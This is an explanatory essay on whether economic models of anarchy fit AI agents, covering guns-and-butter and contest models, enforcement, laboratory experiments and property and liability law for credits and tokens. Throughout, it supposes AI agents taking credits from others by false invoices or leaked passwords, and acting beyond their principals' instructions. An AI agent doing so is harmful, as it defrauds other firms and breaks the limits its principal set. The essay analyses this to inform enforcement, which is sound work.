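# Human Legal Enforcement and the Anarchy Assumption for AI Agents

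## What "anarchy" means in economic models of producing and taking

A branch of economics studies parties who can gain resources either by making things or by taking them from others. Its models usually assume anarchy, which here means that no outside authority enforces property and contracts, not that there is disorder. Economists developed this assumption for nations, tribes, gangs and individuals whom no court or police force can restrain. They use it to work out how many resources such parties put into fighting and how much they lose by it.

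It is unclear whether the anarchy assumption fits AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. An agent acts for a person or firm, called its principal. Principals are subject to law, and their agents run on computers and payment systems that other companies control. Authorities therefore exist, but it is uncertain whether any of them can, in practice, make an agent give back what it has taken.

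Suppose two firms each run an agent on a marketplace where agents buy and sell small jobs for credits. One agent can earn credits by doing jobs, or it can take them from the other agent's account by billing for work it never did or by using a leaked password. Taking credits in these ways is appropriation, which means gaining resources by taking what others hold or produce, or by pressing a claim to it, instead of producing. The victim can guard its own account, which is self-help. A third-party enforcer is a court, state or private body that is not a party to the dispute and can make a party give back what it took, pay or stop. Here the enforcer might be the marketplace operator, who can reverse the transfer, or a court, which can order the taker's firm to repay. If no such body can act, the two agents are in the anarchy that the economic models describe.

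### Guns and butter

Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, sets out the basic model for two countries. Country i has resources Rᵢ, a composite of labour, land and capital, and divides them between guns (Gᵢ) and butter (Bᵢ). Butter stands for everything that people can consume. Guns stand for everything that a party spends on winning a fight or making a threat, and nobody enjoys them for their own sake. Each unit that does not go into guns yields βᵢ units of butter, so that

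Bᵢ = βᵢ(Rᵢ − Gᵢ).

For the agents on the marketplace, R might be a day of computing time. Butter would be the time an agent spends on paid work, and guns would be the time it spends breaking into the other's account or keeping the other out of its own.

A contest success function is the formula that turns each side's fighting effort into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. The commonest one is

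p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ),

with p₂ = 1 − p₁, and an even chance for both if neither has any guns. The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage in guns is. A party with twice its rival's guns wins two times in three if m = 1, but only about 59 times in a hundred if m = ½. Skaperdas suggests a higher m for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, add that a high m can also mean that luck plays a smaller part. They knew of no empirical estimates of such functions when they wrote, so the numbers below illustrate a mechanism and predict nothing.

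The winner takes both parties' butter, so party 1's expected payoff is p₁(B₁ + B₂). If both parties are risk-neutral, p₁ can also represent the fraction of the total that party 1 receives when they divide it without a fight.

Now let the parties be identical, with resources R each and β = 1. Party 1 chooses G₁ to make p₁(2R − G₁ − G₂) as large as possible. One more gun raises its share of the total and also shrinks the total. At the best choice the gain just equals the loss:

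(∂p₁/∂G₁)(2R − G₁ − G₂) = p₁.

Party 2 faces the same problem, so both settle on the same G. At that point p₁ is ½ and the slope ∂p₁/∂G₁ is m/(4G). Putting these in gives m(R − G)/(2G) = ½, and hence

G = mR/(1 + m).

Each party consumes half of what the two produce, which comes to R/(1 + m).

With R = 100 and m = 1, each side puts 50 into guns and consumes 50. Neither can do better by changing only its own choice. If party 1 cut its guns to 40, total butter would rise to 110, but its share would fall to four ninths and it would get about 48.9. If it raised them to 60, it would get six elevenths of 90, about 49.1. Under perfectly secure property, neither would need guns and each would produce and consume 100, so arming halves each side's consumption without changing the equal split.

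Both parties would gain if they both kept a promise to disarm. But if party 2 disarmed, party 1 could put a single unit into guns and take all of the remaining 199. The promise is therefore useful only if someone can enforce it against party 1.

When the parties differ in productivity, the less productive one can end up richer under anarchy than under secure property, because it gives up less output for each hour it spends arming. Suppose party 1 is four times as productive as party 2, with R = 100 for both and m = 1. Secure property would give party 1 an income of 400 and party 2 an income of 100. Under anarchy, by Garfinkel and Skaperdas's formulas, party 1 puts about 42 of its 100 into arms and party 2 about 83. Together they make about 250 units of butter, and party 2 gets two thirds of it, about 167. Skaperdas warns against taking this literally, since the inverse relation between productivity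 and power does not hold in every version of the model. If it does carry over to AI agents, the least productive agents have the most to gain from a lack of enforcement.

Differences in wealth matter less than one might expect. If one party has 120 and the other 80, and both are equally productive, each still puts 50 into arms and consumes 50. The poorer side puts a larger share of its resources into fighting because it has less to lose by neglecting production. Jack Hirshleifer, the economist who did most to start this literature, called this tendency the paradox of power.

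### What the assumption does and does not include

Skaperdas writes that under anarchy there is "no higher authority", such as laws, courts or police. The parties have to enforce any contract themselves. This assumption appears in three places in the equations. All the butter is open to contest, because no court protects any of it. The payoffs contain no penalty for taking. And each party chooses its guns freely, because a contract to limit them would not bind. The basic model is the extreme case, and economists can relax the assumption by degrees by making property partly secure or adding an expected sanction.

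Anarchy in this sense can be orderly. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, defines it as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources "without regulation from above", and calls it a spontaneous order. He also thinks it is fragile, lasting only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns (a low enough m in the formula) and everyone's income stays above what they need to survive. Otherwise it may give way to a hierarchy, or to "amorphy", where nobody holds resources long enough to defend them, as with fish feeding in the open sea. Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described life in anarchy as "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short", thought no social order was possible under it. *Anarchy Unbound*, a book of essays, argues that anarchy works better than most people think. The economic model does not depend on either view.

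Anarchy can also exist without open fighting. Fighting is destructive, so two parties who know each other's strength will often prefer to divide the butter without it. Each side's guns then strengthen its bargaining position and hold the other side to the deal. This is still anarchy because no outsider guarantees the deal. Garfinkel and Skaperdas work out how much the parties arm under different ways of settling. The table applies their formulas to R = 100, m = 1 and a fight that would destroy half of the butter.

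| Situation | Guns per party | Consumption per party |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly secure property | 0 | 100 |
| Anarchy, settlement that splits the gain from not fighting equally | 33 | 67 |
| Anarchy, settlement in proportion to the chances of winning | 50 | 50 |
| Anarchy, open fight | 50 | 25 |

A peaceful marketplace therefore doesn't prove that property there is secure. In the settlement rows, nobody fights, but each party still loses between a third and a half of what it could have had. Expecting peace can also increase arming. Skaperdas gives a variant with a prize of fixed size in which parties who expect to divide it according to their chances of winning arm more heavily than parties who expect to fight, because a fight would leave less to win.

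Settlement can also fail when the parties look further ahead. In an example from Skaperdas, two sides contest 100 units of butter in each of two periods. Each side uses 20 units per period to arm, and a fight in the first period destroys 20. If they settle, each nets 30 now and 30 later. If they fight, each can expect only 20 now, but the winner eliminates the loser and gets all 100 later without arming, so each side's expected later gain is 50. Fighting is better for both if they value a unit of future butter at more than half a unit today. Rational parties who make no mistakes can therefore end up fighting because they lack an enforceable long-term agreement on arms.

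Norms can also exist under anarchy. The two settlement rows differ only in the rule of division, and the rule that gives less weight to guns leaves both parties better off. Skaperdas concludes that norms against threats can lower arming and raise welfare even where no ultimate authority exists, without much change in the parties' relative positions. He is thinking of relations between states, where international law and diplomacy partly serve this purpose.

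In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026) consider whether a norm can hold without an enforcer. Their example is what the economist Thomas Schelling called a "cross-my-heart" society, in which parties split whatever is in dispute evenly and ignore guns. If everyone follows the norm, nobody arms, so a single deviator could buy a trivial quantity of guns and win for certain. The deviator would get whatever survived the fight, instead of the half it would get by keeping to the norm. In a one-off encounter, the norm therefore holds only if fighting destroys at least half of what is at stake. If fighting destroys less, the rule of division has to give some weight to the parties' relative strength. That weight must be at least 0.2 if a fifth is lost, and the minimum rises towards 1 as the losses approach zero.

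That result is discouraging for AI agents. Taking credits from another agent's account can do damage, such as interrupting work, but it doesn't destroy the credits, so a norm of ignoring strength looks weak between agents that meet only once. Repeated dealings may help, since Skaperdas and Vaidya think such a norm is more likely to last in small societies whose members can punish one another over time.

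Appropriation can occur without anarchy. Skaperdas and Vaidya count lawsuits and lobbying as conflict because each side's spending works against the other's, and they use contest success functions to describe how litigants compete to persuade a judge. A firm that wins money on a weak legal claim has engaged in appropriation, but not under anarchy, because an authority can enforce the result.

### Where the assumption came from

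Most economic theory assumes that property rights are enforced perfectly and at no cost. Garfinkel and Skaperdas credit the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo with the first model of a choice between production and appropriation, in a 1954 book on economic development, but say it had no discernible influence.

The current literature dates from the late 1980s. Hirshleifer (1988), in *The analytics of continuing conflict*, treated taking as an ordinary economic activity that rational individuals, groups or nations pursue alongside peaceful production and exchange, as long as they gain from it. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, showed that conflict is not inevitable even when parties interact only once, and that one party can dominate the other even when they cooperate. Hirshleifer (1995) then examined when anarchy can last.

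In *Swords or Plowshares?*, Grossman and Kim (1995) separated offensive weapons from fortifications, which the basic model treats together as guns. They looked for conditions under which nobody invests in offence and claims to property are fully secure. Property can therefore be safe without a third-party enforcer if defence is good enough. This is directly relevant to software, where much of the protection consists of passwords, encryption and access controls. An agent whose account nobody can break into may hold its credits safely under anarchy. It still has to spend resources on its defences, and they do not protect it against a partner who takes payment and never delivers.

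Economists built these models only partly for states, which have no court above them. Skaperdas uses two countries as his example but notes that relations between states are not the main concern of the research. Hirshleifer (2009), in *Anarchy and its breakdown*, a book version of the 1995 article, begins with a wider range of examples: struggles between nations over resources, gang warfare in Chicago under Prohibition, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and animals defending territories. He observes that human groups from tribes to nations have law inside them, while their dealings with one another remain mainly anarchic. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe pockets of anarchy inside modern countries. Organised crime grows where the state provides no enforcement, whether because it has prohibited a trade such as drugs, because a region is remote from the seat of government, or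 because state institutions have collapsed.

In each of the human cases, enforcement is missing for an identifiable reason. Chicago bootleggers could not sue over a stolen shipment, and no court has the power to compel nations. Two firms whose agents trade on a marketplace are not obviously in either position, since each can sue the other and the marketplace has its own rules.

### Three premises about AI agents

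Courts, police and private operators exist, so a claim that AI agents act under anarchy must mean that these enforcers fail in practice when one agent takes from another. To undo or punish a taking, an enforcer has to identify the taker, gain control over it or over something its principal values, and do both while the remedy can still be effective. Enforcement can fail on any of these three requirements, and each possible failure is a premise to test.

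- **Identity.** Nobody outside can identify the taker. The victim's records show that credits went to an account, but no one can connect the account with an agent or the agent with a person or firm.
- **Reach.** Nobody outside can get at the taker. Its principal may be known and yet live in a country whose courts will not help, or own nothing that a court could seize, and the credits may sit where no operator can freeze them.
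- **Time.** Nobody outside can act soon enough. The taker is known and within reach, but by the time anyone responds it has spent the credits or passed them through a long series of other accounts.

Failure at any one of these steps can be enough to prevent enforcement. A marketplace's power to freeze accounts instantly is of little use if it cannot tell which account to freeze. A court that knows which firm is responsible can do little if the firm is an empty shell abroad. So anyone who argues that the assumption fits a given kind of taking needs only one of the premises to be true of it, while anyone who denies this has to show that enforcement succeeds at all three steps.

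In the premise about time, what counts as "in time" depends on the remedy. Getting the same credits back may require action within minutes. Compensation from the taker's principal may take two years and still cover the victim's full loss, provided that the law holds the principal responsible and the principal still has money when the judgment comes. A marketplace operator can also quickly stop the transfers it sees, while a slower court deals with some of those it missed.

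The test should include private operators, even though Skaperdas's definition refers to laws, courts and police. His model turns on whether a third party can protect the butter or make an agreement binding, and a marketplace that reverses a fraudulent transfer provides that protection without the state's help. Similarly, Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that even the Chicago Board of Trade, which looks like a textbook free market, runs on many detailed rules, including the organisation's own private ones.

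The premises may also hold for only one of the two agents. In the basic model, the law constrains neither party and both can take. On a marketplace, an agent that works openly for a well-known firm can expect the firm to be held responsible for anything the agent takes, while an agent that nobody can identify can take from it freely. The identifiable agent has to spend resources on defences and cannot safely retaliate. The symmetric equilibrium, in which each side has 50 units of guns, does not describe this situation, where the losses fall mainly on the agent that is subject to enforcement.

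## Enforcement as a matter of degree

A marketplace operator may reverse some fraudulent transfers and miss others, and a court may help only those owners who can afford a lawyer. Property in such a place is neither open to everyone, as under anarchy, nor perfectly secure. One extra parameter lets the guns-and-butter model cover the cases in between. The secure share, written σ, is the fraction of a party's output that enforcement puts beyond the reach of takers. The parties contest only the rest, so party i's payoff becomes

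σBᵢ + (1 − σ)pᵢ(B₁ + B₂).

If σ = 0, this is the payoff under anarchy. If σ = 1, each party keeps exactly what it makes.

### How much a secure share reduces arming

Take the two identical parties of the basic model, with m = 1. One more gun costs party 1 a unit of butter. It would have kept the secure part of that unit for certain, plus its share p₁ of the remainder. In return, the gun raises its share of all the contested butter. At the best choice the gain equals the loss:

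(1 − σ)(∂p₁/∂G₁)(2R − G₁ − G₂) = σ + (1 − σ)p₁.

Solving this in the same way as in the basic model gives

G = R(1 − σ)/2,

and each party consumes the R(1 + σ)/2 that is left. With R = 100:

| Secure share σ | Guns per party | Consumption per party |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (anarchy) | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 95 |
| 1 (perfect security) | 0 | 100 |

In this model, each additional tenth of output that enforcement secures moves the same 5 units from guns to butter, so even weak enforcement is worth having. Risk-neutral parties are also indifferent between an enforcer that protects half of all output and one that has an even chance of restoring all of it.

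This is a worked extension of the basic model, but a published model leads to the same formula. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Boyce and Bruner, 2009) gives every owner a head start θ in defending its own output, which might come from a river along the boundary or from state protection. If X is the total of everyone's guns, party i keeps a fraction (θ + Gᵢ)/(θ + X) of its own output and takes a fraction Gᵢ/(θ + X) of anyone else's. With two parties, each chooses (R − θ)/2 guns, which is the formula above if θ = σR.

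The model also covers larger groups. Each of N parties puts [(N − 1)R − θ]/N into arming, provided production yields enough that nobody prefers to keep resources out of it. If R = 100 and θ = 50, this protection halves arming from 50 to 25 between two parties, but lowers it only from 90 to 85 among ten, because each owner then faces nine possible takers. A safeguard that works well between two agents may therefore do little in a marketplace with thousands, unless it grows stronger as the number of takers rises.

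Security can also be one-sided, as when only party 1 can take without being identified. All of party 1's output is then secure and none of party 2's is, so party 1 receives B₁ + p₁B₂ and party 2 receives p₂B₂. With R = 100 and m = 1, party 1 puts about 17 units into attack and party 2 puts about 28 into defence. Party 1 ends up with about 111, more than the 100 it would have had under perfect security, and party 2 ends up with about 45, less than the 50 it would have had under anarchy. An average level of enforcement can hide this difference, because both parties would consume 75 if the same enforcement secured half of each party's output.

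### The expected sanction

The secure share describes what happens to the goods. An enforcer can also make taking unprofitable by penalising the taker. The expected sanction is the penalty for a taking multiplied by the probability that an enforcer imposes it.

Suppose an agent can take L credits from another agent's account. With probability q an enforcer catches it, and it then has to return L and pay a further penalty F. Otherwise it keeps L. On average, taking brings (1 − q)L − qF, which is zero or less when

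F ≥ L(1 − q)/q.

If the enforcer succeeds half the time, a penalty equal to the sum taken is enough. If it succeeds one time in ten, the penalty has to be nine times that sum.

Success requires the three steps of identity, reach and time, and a fourth: the taker must have enough assets to pay. As an illustration, let the chance of tracing the taker be 0.8 and the chance of success at each of the other three steps be 0.5. Then

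q = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1,

and F must be nine times L, even though no single step is less likely than a coin toss.

Each of these numbers has to be the conditional probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier ones did. Takers whom an enforcer can trace are probably easier to reach than the average taker, since a registered firm leaves records and has an address. Multiplying the averages for all takers would then make q too low.

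Improving some steps in the chain would raise q more than improving others. Perfect tracing would raise q only from 0.1 to 0.125, and the necessary penalty would still be seven times L. Making any one of the other steps certain would double q to 0.2 and cut the necessary penalty to four times L. If any step always fails, q is zero and no penalty of any size deters the taker.

Raising F is an imperfect substitute for raising q. A taker of 100 credits who must return them and pay 900 more needs 1,000 in reachable assets, and fewer takers have 1,000 than have 200. A larger penalty therefore lowers the last probability in the chain, and beyond some point the extra amount cannot be collected. Nonmonetary penalties avoid part of this problem. Expulsion from a marketplace could cost an established agent many times L in future earnings, but an agent whose principal can open a new account would lose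 almost nothing.

Takers also differ in how easily an enforcer can catch them. A fixed penalty of twice the sum taken deters all takers whose chance of being caught, q, is at least one third, and no others. The remaining takings will come mainly from agents that are hard to trace or reach, so an enforcer may have a low success rate in the cases it sees because its threat deters the agents it could easily catch.

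### Deterring the taker and restoring the owner

An enforcer that returns property does not necessarily discourage taking. Suppose a marketplace reverses nine in ten fraudulent transfers, each worth L, and imposes no penalty. Owners get back 90 per cent of what they lose, but a taker still gains L/10 on average from each attempt and will keep trying if attempts cost it nothing. A penalty of only L/9 on each reversed transfer would remove the profit.

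A heavy penalty that enforcers rarely impose has the opposite weakness. With q = 0.1 and F = 9L, taking is not profitable on average, so a taker who calculates correctly will leave the account alone. But some will miscalculate or underestimate their chance of being caught, and their victims recover nothing in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth case, the owner gets ten times its loss if the law awards the penalty to the victim, but only the original sum if the penalty goes to the state. Insurance, by contrast, can compensate the owner in full without penalizing the taker.

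An AI agent's principal needs different evidence for each of the two aims. To decide how much to spend on guarding an account, the principal needs to know how often takers try and how much owners recover. Predicting whether agents will turn to taking at all requires knowing what takers expect to lose.

### Courts as contests

The discussion so far has assumed that the enforcer knows who owns what, but many disputes between agents will be less clear. An agent that billed for a badly done job may have committed fraud or merely worked poorly, and its principal can argue for either reading. Robson and Skaperdas's *Costly Enforcement of Property Rights and the Coase Theorem* models such a dispute as a contest in which the parties spend on lawyers, researchers and expert witnesses instead of guns.

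Their example is a rancher whose cattle trample a farmer's crops. It is unclear which of them has the right to decide how many cattle the rancher may keep. If they go to court, the winner decides. The rancher spends eᵣ on preparing the case, the farmer spends e_f, and in the simplest version the rancher wins with probability

φeᵣ / [φeᵣ + (1 − φ)e_f].

The number φ measures how far the law and the facts favour the rancher before anyone spends anything. The right is clear at φ = 1 or φ = 0 and least clear at φ = ½, where the formula is the contest success function with m = 1. In an earlier version of the paper, Robson and Skaperdas (2002) note that in this case the same mathematics can describe violence.

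If both sides have V at stake and go to court without bargaining, each spends φ(1 − φ)V. With V = 100 and completely unclear rights (φ = 0.5), each spends 25, so legal costs consume half the value in dispute. Two parties who fight over a fixed prize of 100 under anarchy, with m = 1, also spend 25 each. Legal spending falls to 9 each at φ = 0.9 and to about 1 each at φ = 0.99. Having a court is therefore not enough to end costly appropriation. Clear rights reduce the spending because they leave little for either side to gain by arguing. Where rights are vague, a court changes the means of appropriation from force to legal argument, which can still be valuable because lawsuits avoid the physical destruction that fighting can cause.

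When the stakes are unequal, the amount spent on a dispute depends on which side the law favours. Suppose the rancher has 100 at stake and the farmer 25, and the law favours one of them at nine to one. By Robson and Skaperdas's formulas, the two together spend about 3 if the law favours the rancher and about 27 if it favours the farmer, because the rancher then has a weak position but a strong reason to fight. An official who knows only which side has more at stake can therefore avoid most of the spending by giving that side the presumption. The operator of a marketplace for agents could apply the same rule in its terms, provided it can tell in advance which side usually has more at stake.

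The parties can also settle before trial, which spares them the costs of the hearing. They still have to prepare, because each side's share of the settlement depends on how it would fare in court and nobody can enforce an agreement to hire no lawyers. Robson and Skaperdas find that when the parties expect to settle, the initial presumption no longer affects their total spending, and they may spend more on preparation than if they expected a trial. In the example with stakes of 100 and 25 and a presumption for the rancher, total spending with a trial would be about 3, even if the trial added 50% to preparation costs. Parties who expect to settle spend about 9, because preparation now also gets the farmer a share of the rancher's larger gain. A settlement may still be better overall if it leads to a more sensible number of cattle.

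### When a trial is better than a settlement

In a one-off dispute where both sides know the strength of the case, settling after preparation always saves money. Like open fighting under anarchy, a trial can become worthwhile if the parties look further ahead. A settlement leaves the right as unclear as before, so both sides have to prepare again next time, while a ruling can clarify it permanently. In Robson and Skaperdas's two-period version, the parties go to court if the preparation costs they would save later, valued in today's money, exceed the additional cost of a trial now. Suppose each would otherwise spend 15 next year and values next year's money at 0.9 of today's. A ruling saves them 27 together, so they go to trial if the additional cost of the trial is less than 27.

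McBride, Skaperdas and Tsai (2014), in *Why Go to Court?*, extend this to a dispute with no fixed end and test it on people. Two parties contest an asset that yields 100 in every period. Contesting it costs each party K in preparation per period, a trial costs each a further C, and δ is the value today of one unit in the next period. Once both have prepared, they prefer a trial when

C < δK/(1 − δ).

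The right-hand side is the present value of all future preparation. With K = 30 and C = 20, the parties settle if they ignore the future (δ = 0). If δ = 0.75, the right-hand side is 90 and they go to court.

Whether a dispute arises depends on how secure the right is. A party with a 10 per cent chance of winning stays out both when only the present counts and when δ = 0.75. In the first case, its expected share of 10 is less than the 30 it would spend on preparation. In the second, the asset is worth 400 in total, but a 10 per cent chance of it is worth only 40, which is less than the costs of 50. A party with a 25 per cent chance stays out when only the present counts but goes to trial when δ = 0.75. Clear rights thus protect property partly by discouraging weak claims, even if no trial takes place.

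In the experiment, 144 university students played disputes over 100 points and then over 400 points, which stood for four periods. The chances of winning were 50–50, 25–75 or 10–90, depending on the session. Students prepared cases more often in the long 25–75 disputes, as the theory predicts, but 58 per cent of the weaker parties still stayed out where the theory predicts they would contest. Trials also became more common in those disputes. In the 10–90 session, trials rose from 11 to 20 per cent of disputes, although the theory predicts none. In the 50–50 session, the longer horizon did not change the trial rate, although the theory predicts a change from settlement to trial.

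McBride and his colleagues suspected that the students in the 50–50 session had trouble working out their expected payoffs. When they ran another 50–50 session that displayed those payoffs on the screen, trials increased with the horizon in a way much closer to the prediction. An AI agent could do this arithmetic without help, so agents in repeated disputes may follow the theory more closely than the students did. If so, two firms whose agents trade every day would have good reason to want an early ruling on an unclear right. Robson and Skaperdas say that their analysis applies to private arbitrators as well as state courts, provided the parties have agreed to accept the arbitrators' decisions.

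### Anarchy and government in the laboratory

Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, compared groups with and without a government. Each group had ten undergraduates, who chose separately in each of 30 rounds whether to be producers or predators. Producers divided their time between making output and defending it, and predators lived on what they took. The instructions used neutral names, such as "Type A" for predators. Three groups played without a government. In three others, an eleventh student acted as a government agent and set how much time every producer had to spend on defence. The agent earned the same as a producer and could not punish anyone.

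Duffy and Kim set the effectiveness of predation so that, without a government, the theory predicted seven predators out of ten, with producers spending 70 per cent of their time on defence. With a government, it predicted no predators, with producers spending 80 per cent of their time on defence. The table gives the averages over the last ten rounds.

| | Predators out of 10 | Producers' time spent on defence |
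|---|---|---|
| No government, predicted | 7 | 70% |
| No government, observed | 7.47 | 56% |
| Government, predicted | 0 | 80% |
| Government, observed | 0.57 | 79% |

In the predicted outcome without a government, a predator earns $0.60 a round and a producer $0.41. With a government, everyone earns $1.20. Producers could have defended themselves just as heavily without being told to, but each one's defence protected all of them, and most preferred to leave it to others. In one group without a government, defence averaged only 29 per cent over the last ten rounds. Twice in that session, all ten players chose predation, so nobody produced anything, an outcome Hirshleifer called amorphy.

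Even when the government succeeded, players earned only a fifth of the $6.00 a round that each would have earned if nobody had taken anything or needed defence. All three government agents tried to get closer to that outcome by lowering the defence requirement from 80 to 70 per cent. Each time, between four and eight players became predators. By Duffy and Kim's formula, predation stops being profitable once defence takes up more than about 77 per cent of producers' time, so a small cut that went below this threshold removed nearly all of the protection. The gradual gains in the secure-share model therefore depend on parties adjusting how much they take. When parties must choose to be either full-time producers or full-time predators, enforcement can have little effect until it reaches a threshold, and then stop almost all taking at once.

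This government was more like a platform that makes every user adopt the same security measures than like a court. Duffy and Kim leave open whether a recommendation would have worked as well as a command. The question matters for marketplaces because publishing security advice costs an operator much less than checking that every agent follows it.

### Paying for protection voluntarily

Parties without a government could also pool resources to protect property. In Boyce and Bruner's model, nobody does so if everyone chooses guns, production and contributions at the same time. Guns are always the better choice because they help a party both keep its own output and take from others. Contributing to common protection also helps a party keep its output, but makes it harder to take from others.

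The result changes if the parties have to make irreversible contributions first. Each then knows that common protection will make guns less useful to everyone in the next stage, including its rivals. Bruner and Boyce (2013), in *Voluntary Contributions to Property Rights*, tested this with people who each had $10 to divide in every round. They played 20 rounds, about half in groups of two and half in groups of four, with new anonymous partners each time. Their formulas predict these choices:

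| Group size and order of choices | Common protection | Conflict | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, all choices at once | $0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Two players, protection first | $3.33 | $0 | $6.67 |
| Four players, all choices at once | $0 | $7.50 | $2.50 |
| Four players, protection first | $2.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |

Contributions were not statistically different from zero when players made all their choices at once. When players decided on protection first, they contributed, spent less on conflict and produced more. But they contributed less than the theory predicts, and their contributions declined over the rounds. Larger groups fought more and produced less, although average contributions hardly changed with group size.

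The California gold rush may be a case of the same problem outside the laboratory. According to Boyce and Bruner, the first miners had no state to record their claims, so they agreed on claim sizes at meetings and helped one another keep claim jumpers away. Some 40,000 newcomers arrived in 1849, and Boyce and Bruner attribute the system's later collapse to miners who left protection to others. They also consider a king who taxes everyone and provides the protection himself. He can end conflict entirely, but he can also use his power to take the property he protects. A marketplace operator that holds every agent's credits is in a somewhat similar position, although a court may be able to restrain it.

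### From students to AI agents

These experiments are useful evidence about incentives. When protection made taking less profitable, most people took less, including people who did not know the theory and had no personal ties to the other players. An AI agent whose goal is to earn credits faces the same incentives, so it is reasonable to expect that it would also take less. However, the figure of seven predators out of ten is not an estimate of how many AI agents would steal, because it results from the payoffs Duffy and Kim chose.

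Agents differ from students in ways that could change the outcome in different directions. Developers may train an agent to refuse theft, which would reduce taking if the agent recognised a false invoice as theft. The students saw neutral labels, which gave them little reason to think about stealing. Agents may also decide less independently than students. In Duffy and Kim's equilibrium without a government, some players produce while others take from them. Ten copies of the same AI model, given the same information, might all choose the same role, and if they all chose predation, there would be nothing to take.

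The laboratory experiments also relied on conditions that may not hold for AI agents. The software recorded which player made each choice, so no student could act under a false name. It applied every rule immediately and held all the earnings until the end of the session, so no student could spend the money or move it abroad before then. The experiments therefore help predict what agents will do once protection exists, but they cannot show whether anyone can provide it.

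## Who owns what an agent holds, and who answers when an agent takes

Outside the laboratory, the victim of a taking has to start with property and liability law, under which an AI agent cannot own anything, sue or be sued. If firm A's agent takes 100 credits from the account that firm B's agent uses, the legal dispute is between firm A and firm B. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law on people who act for others, classifies a computer program as only an instrumentality of whoever uses it.

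A court can therefore help firm B only if B has a right in what its agent held and a ground for holding firm A liable for what A's agent did.

### What the principal owns

Much of what an agent holds is a promise from someone else. A bank balance is a debt that the bank owes its customer, and courts have long treated that debt as the customer's property. Marketplace credits and prepaid computing credits are also claims against a company, but the company writes the terms, which commonly let credits expire, forbid their sale and allow the company to cancel them. B's right to its 100 credits depends on those terms, and B may do better to press the company to restore the credits than to pursue A. An account is usually a weaker claim still, because it is permission to use a service and the provider can often withdraw it.

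Blockchain tokens such as bitcoin are harder to classify because nobody owes the holder anything. English law traditionally divides personal property into things in possession, which are physical objects, and things in action, which are rights that the owner can enforce only by suing. Tokens fit neither description well. English judges had been treating them as property since 2019, and Parliament confirmed in the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 that this was possible. The act became law on 2 December 2025 and covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Its one substantive rule is that a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither traditional category. Parliament left the courts to decide which things qualify.

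In the United States, property in tokens is mainly a matter of state law. Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code is a 2022 model law that most states have enacted. It covers "controllable electronic records", which include bitcoin. A person controls such a record if they can enjoy substantially all of its benefit, prevent others from doing so, transfer that power and show that they have it. An owner can keep control even if the system transfers the record automatically under some conditions, which suits a principal whose agent makes payments.

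Article 12 also protects honest buyers. Someone who gives value for a token, obtains control of it and has no notice of anyone else's claim takes it free of that claim. If A's agent steals B's tokens and immediately spends them with an honest seller, B can still sue A but can no longer reclaim the tokens.

Data is the hardest of these holdings to own. An English court held in the 1970s that a student who obtained an examination paper in advance had not stolen the information in it, because information was not property under the law of theft. Copying also leaves the owner with the data, so there may be nothing to give back. The owner has to rely on copyright, trade-secret law or a duty of confidence. Computing time once raised a similar problem. In 1977 Virginia's Supreme Court overturned a student's larceny conviction for using a university computer without permission, because larceny did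 not cover services. The state legislature then changed the law.

### What the victim has to prove

Even when the property right is clear, A may not be liable. The main claims differ in what B must prove about A's state of mind and what A could have foreseen. The table gives the general position in common-law countries, except for the second row, which describes the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute.

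| Claim | What happened | State of mind | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | The defendant took control of the victim's property | Intent to take control, even in the honest belief of owning it | Not required |
| Unauthorised computer access | The defendant entered a computer without permission and obtained information, causing at least $5,000 of loss within a year | Intent | Not a separate requirement |
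| Fraud | The victim relied on a false statement and lost by it | Knowledge that the statement was false, or recklessness about it | Minor role |
| Breach of contract | The defendant broke a promise to the victim | Usually irrelevant | Limits compensation to losses foreseeable when the parties made the contract |
| Negligence | The defendant's carelessness harmed someone to whom it owed a duty of care | Irrelevant | Required for the general kind of harm |

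If A's manager told the agent to send B false invoices, the agent's autonomy hardly matters, because the manager intended the result. The case is more difficult if the manager only told the agent to earn as many credits as it could, and the agent then began billing for work it had never done.

B's fraud claim then has a problem, because no human at A knew the invoices were false. Singapore's highest court faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine caused it to fill orders from B2C2's trading program at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that B2C2 must have known the prices were a mistake, but no human at B2C2 had watched the trades. The court therefore looked at what the programmer had known and intended. He had not set out to exploit such a mistake, so the contracts stood, and Quoine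 had broken its agreement by reversing the trades. The program always gave the same output for the same input, so its programmer's state of mind was a fair guide to what it did. But an AI agent chooses its own methods, so whoever built or instructed it may never have thought about invoices.

An honest mistake is no excuse for conversion, so it looks easier to prove, but A must still have intended to take control of the credits. It is unclear whether deploying an agent to earn money counts as that intent. English courts also confine conversion to physical objects, and the 2025 act does not change that. American courts are more flexible. In 2003 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, allowed a conversion claim over a domain name.

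Negligence suits the case better. B would have to prove that A could have foreseen that an agent with such an instruction and access to billing might bill for things it should not, but not that A could have foreseen these particular invoices. That becomes easier to prove as reports of agents breaking rules accumulate. The main obstacle is that courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss, and B has lost only credits.

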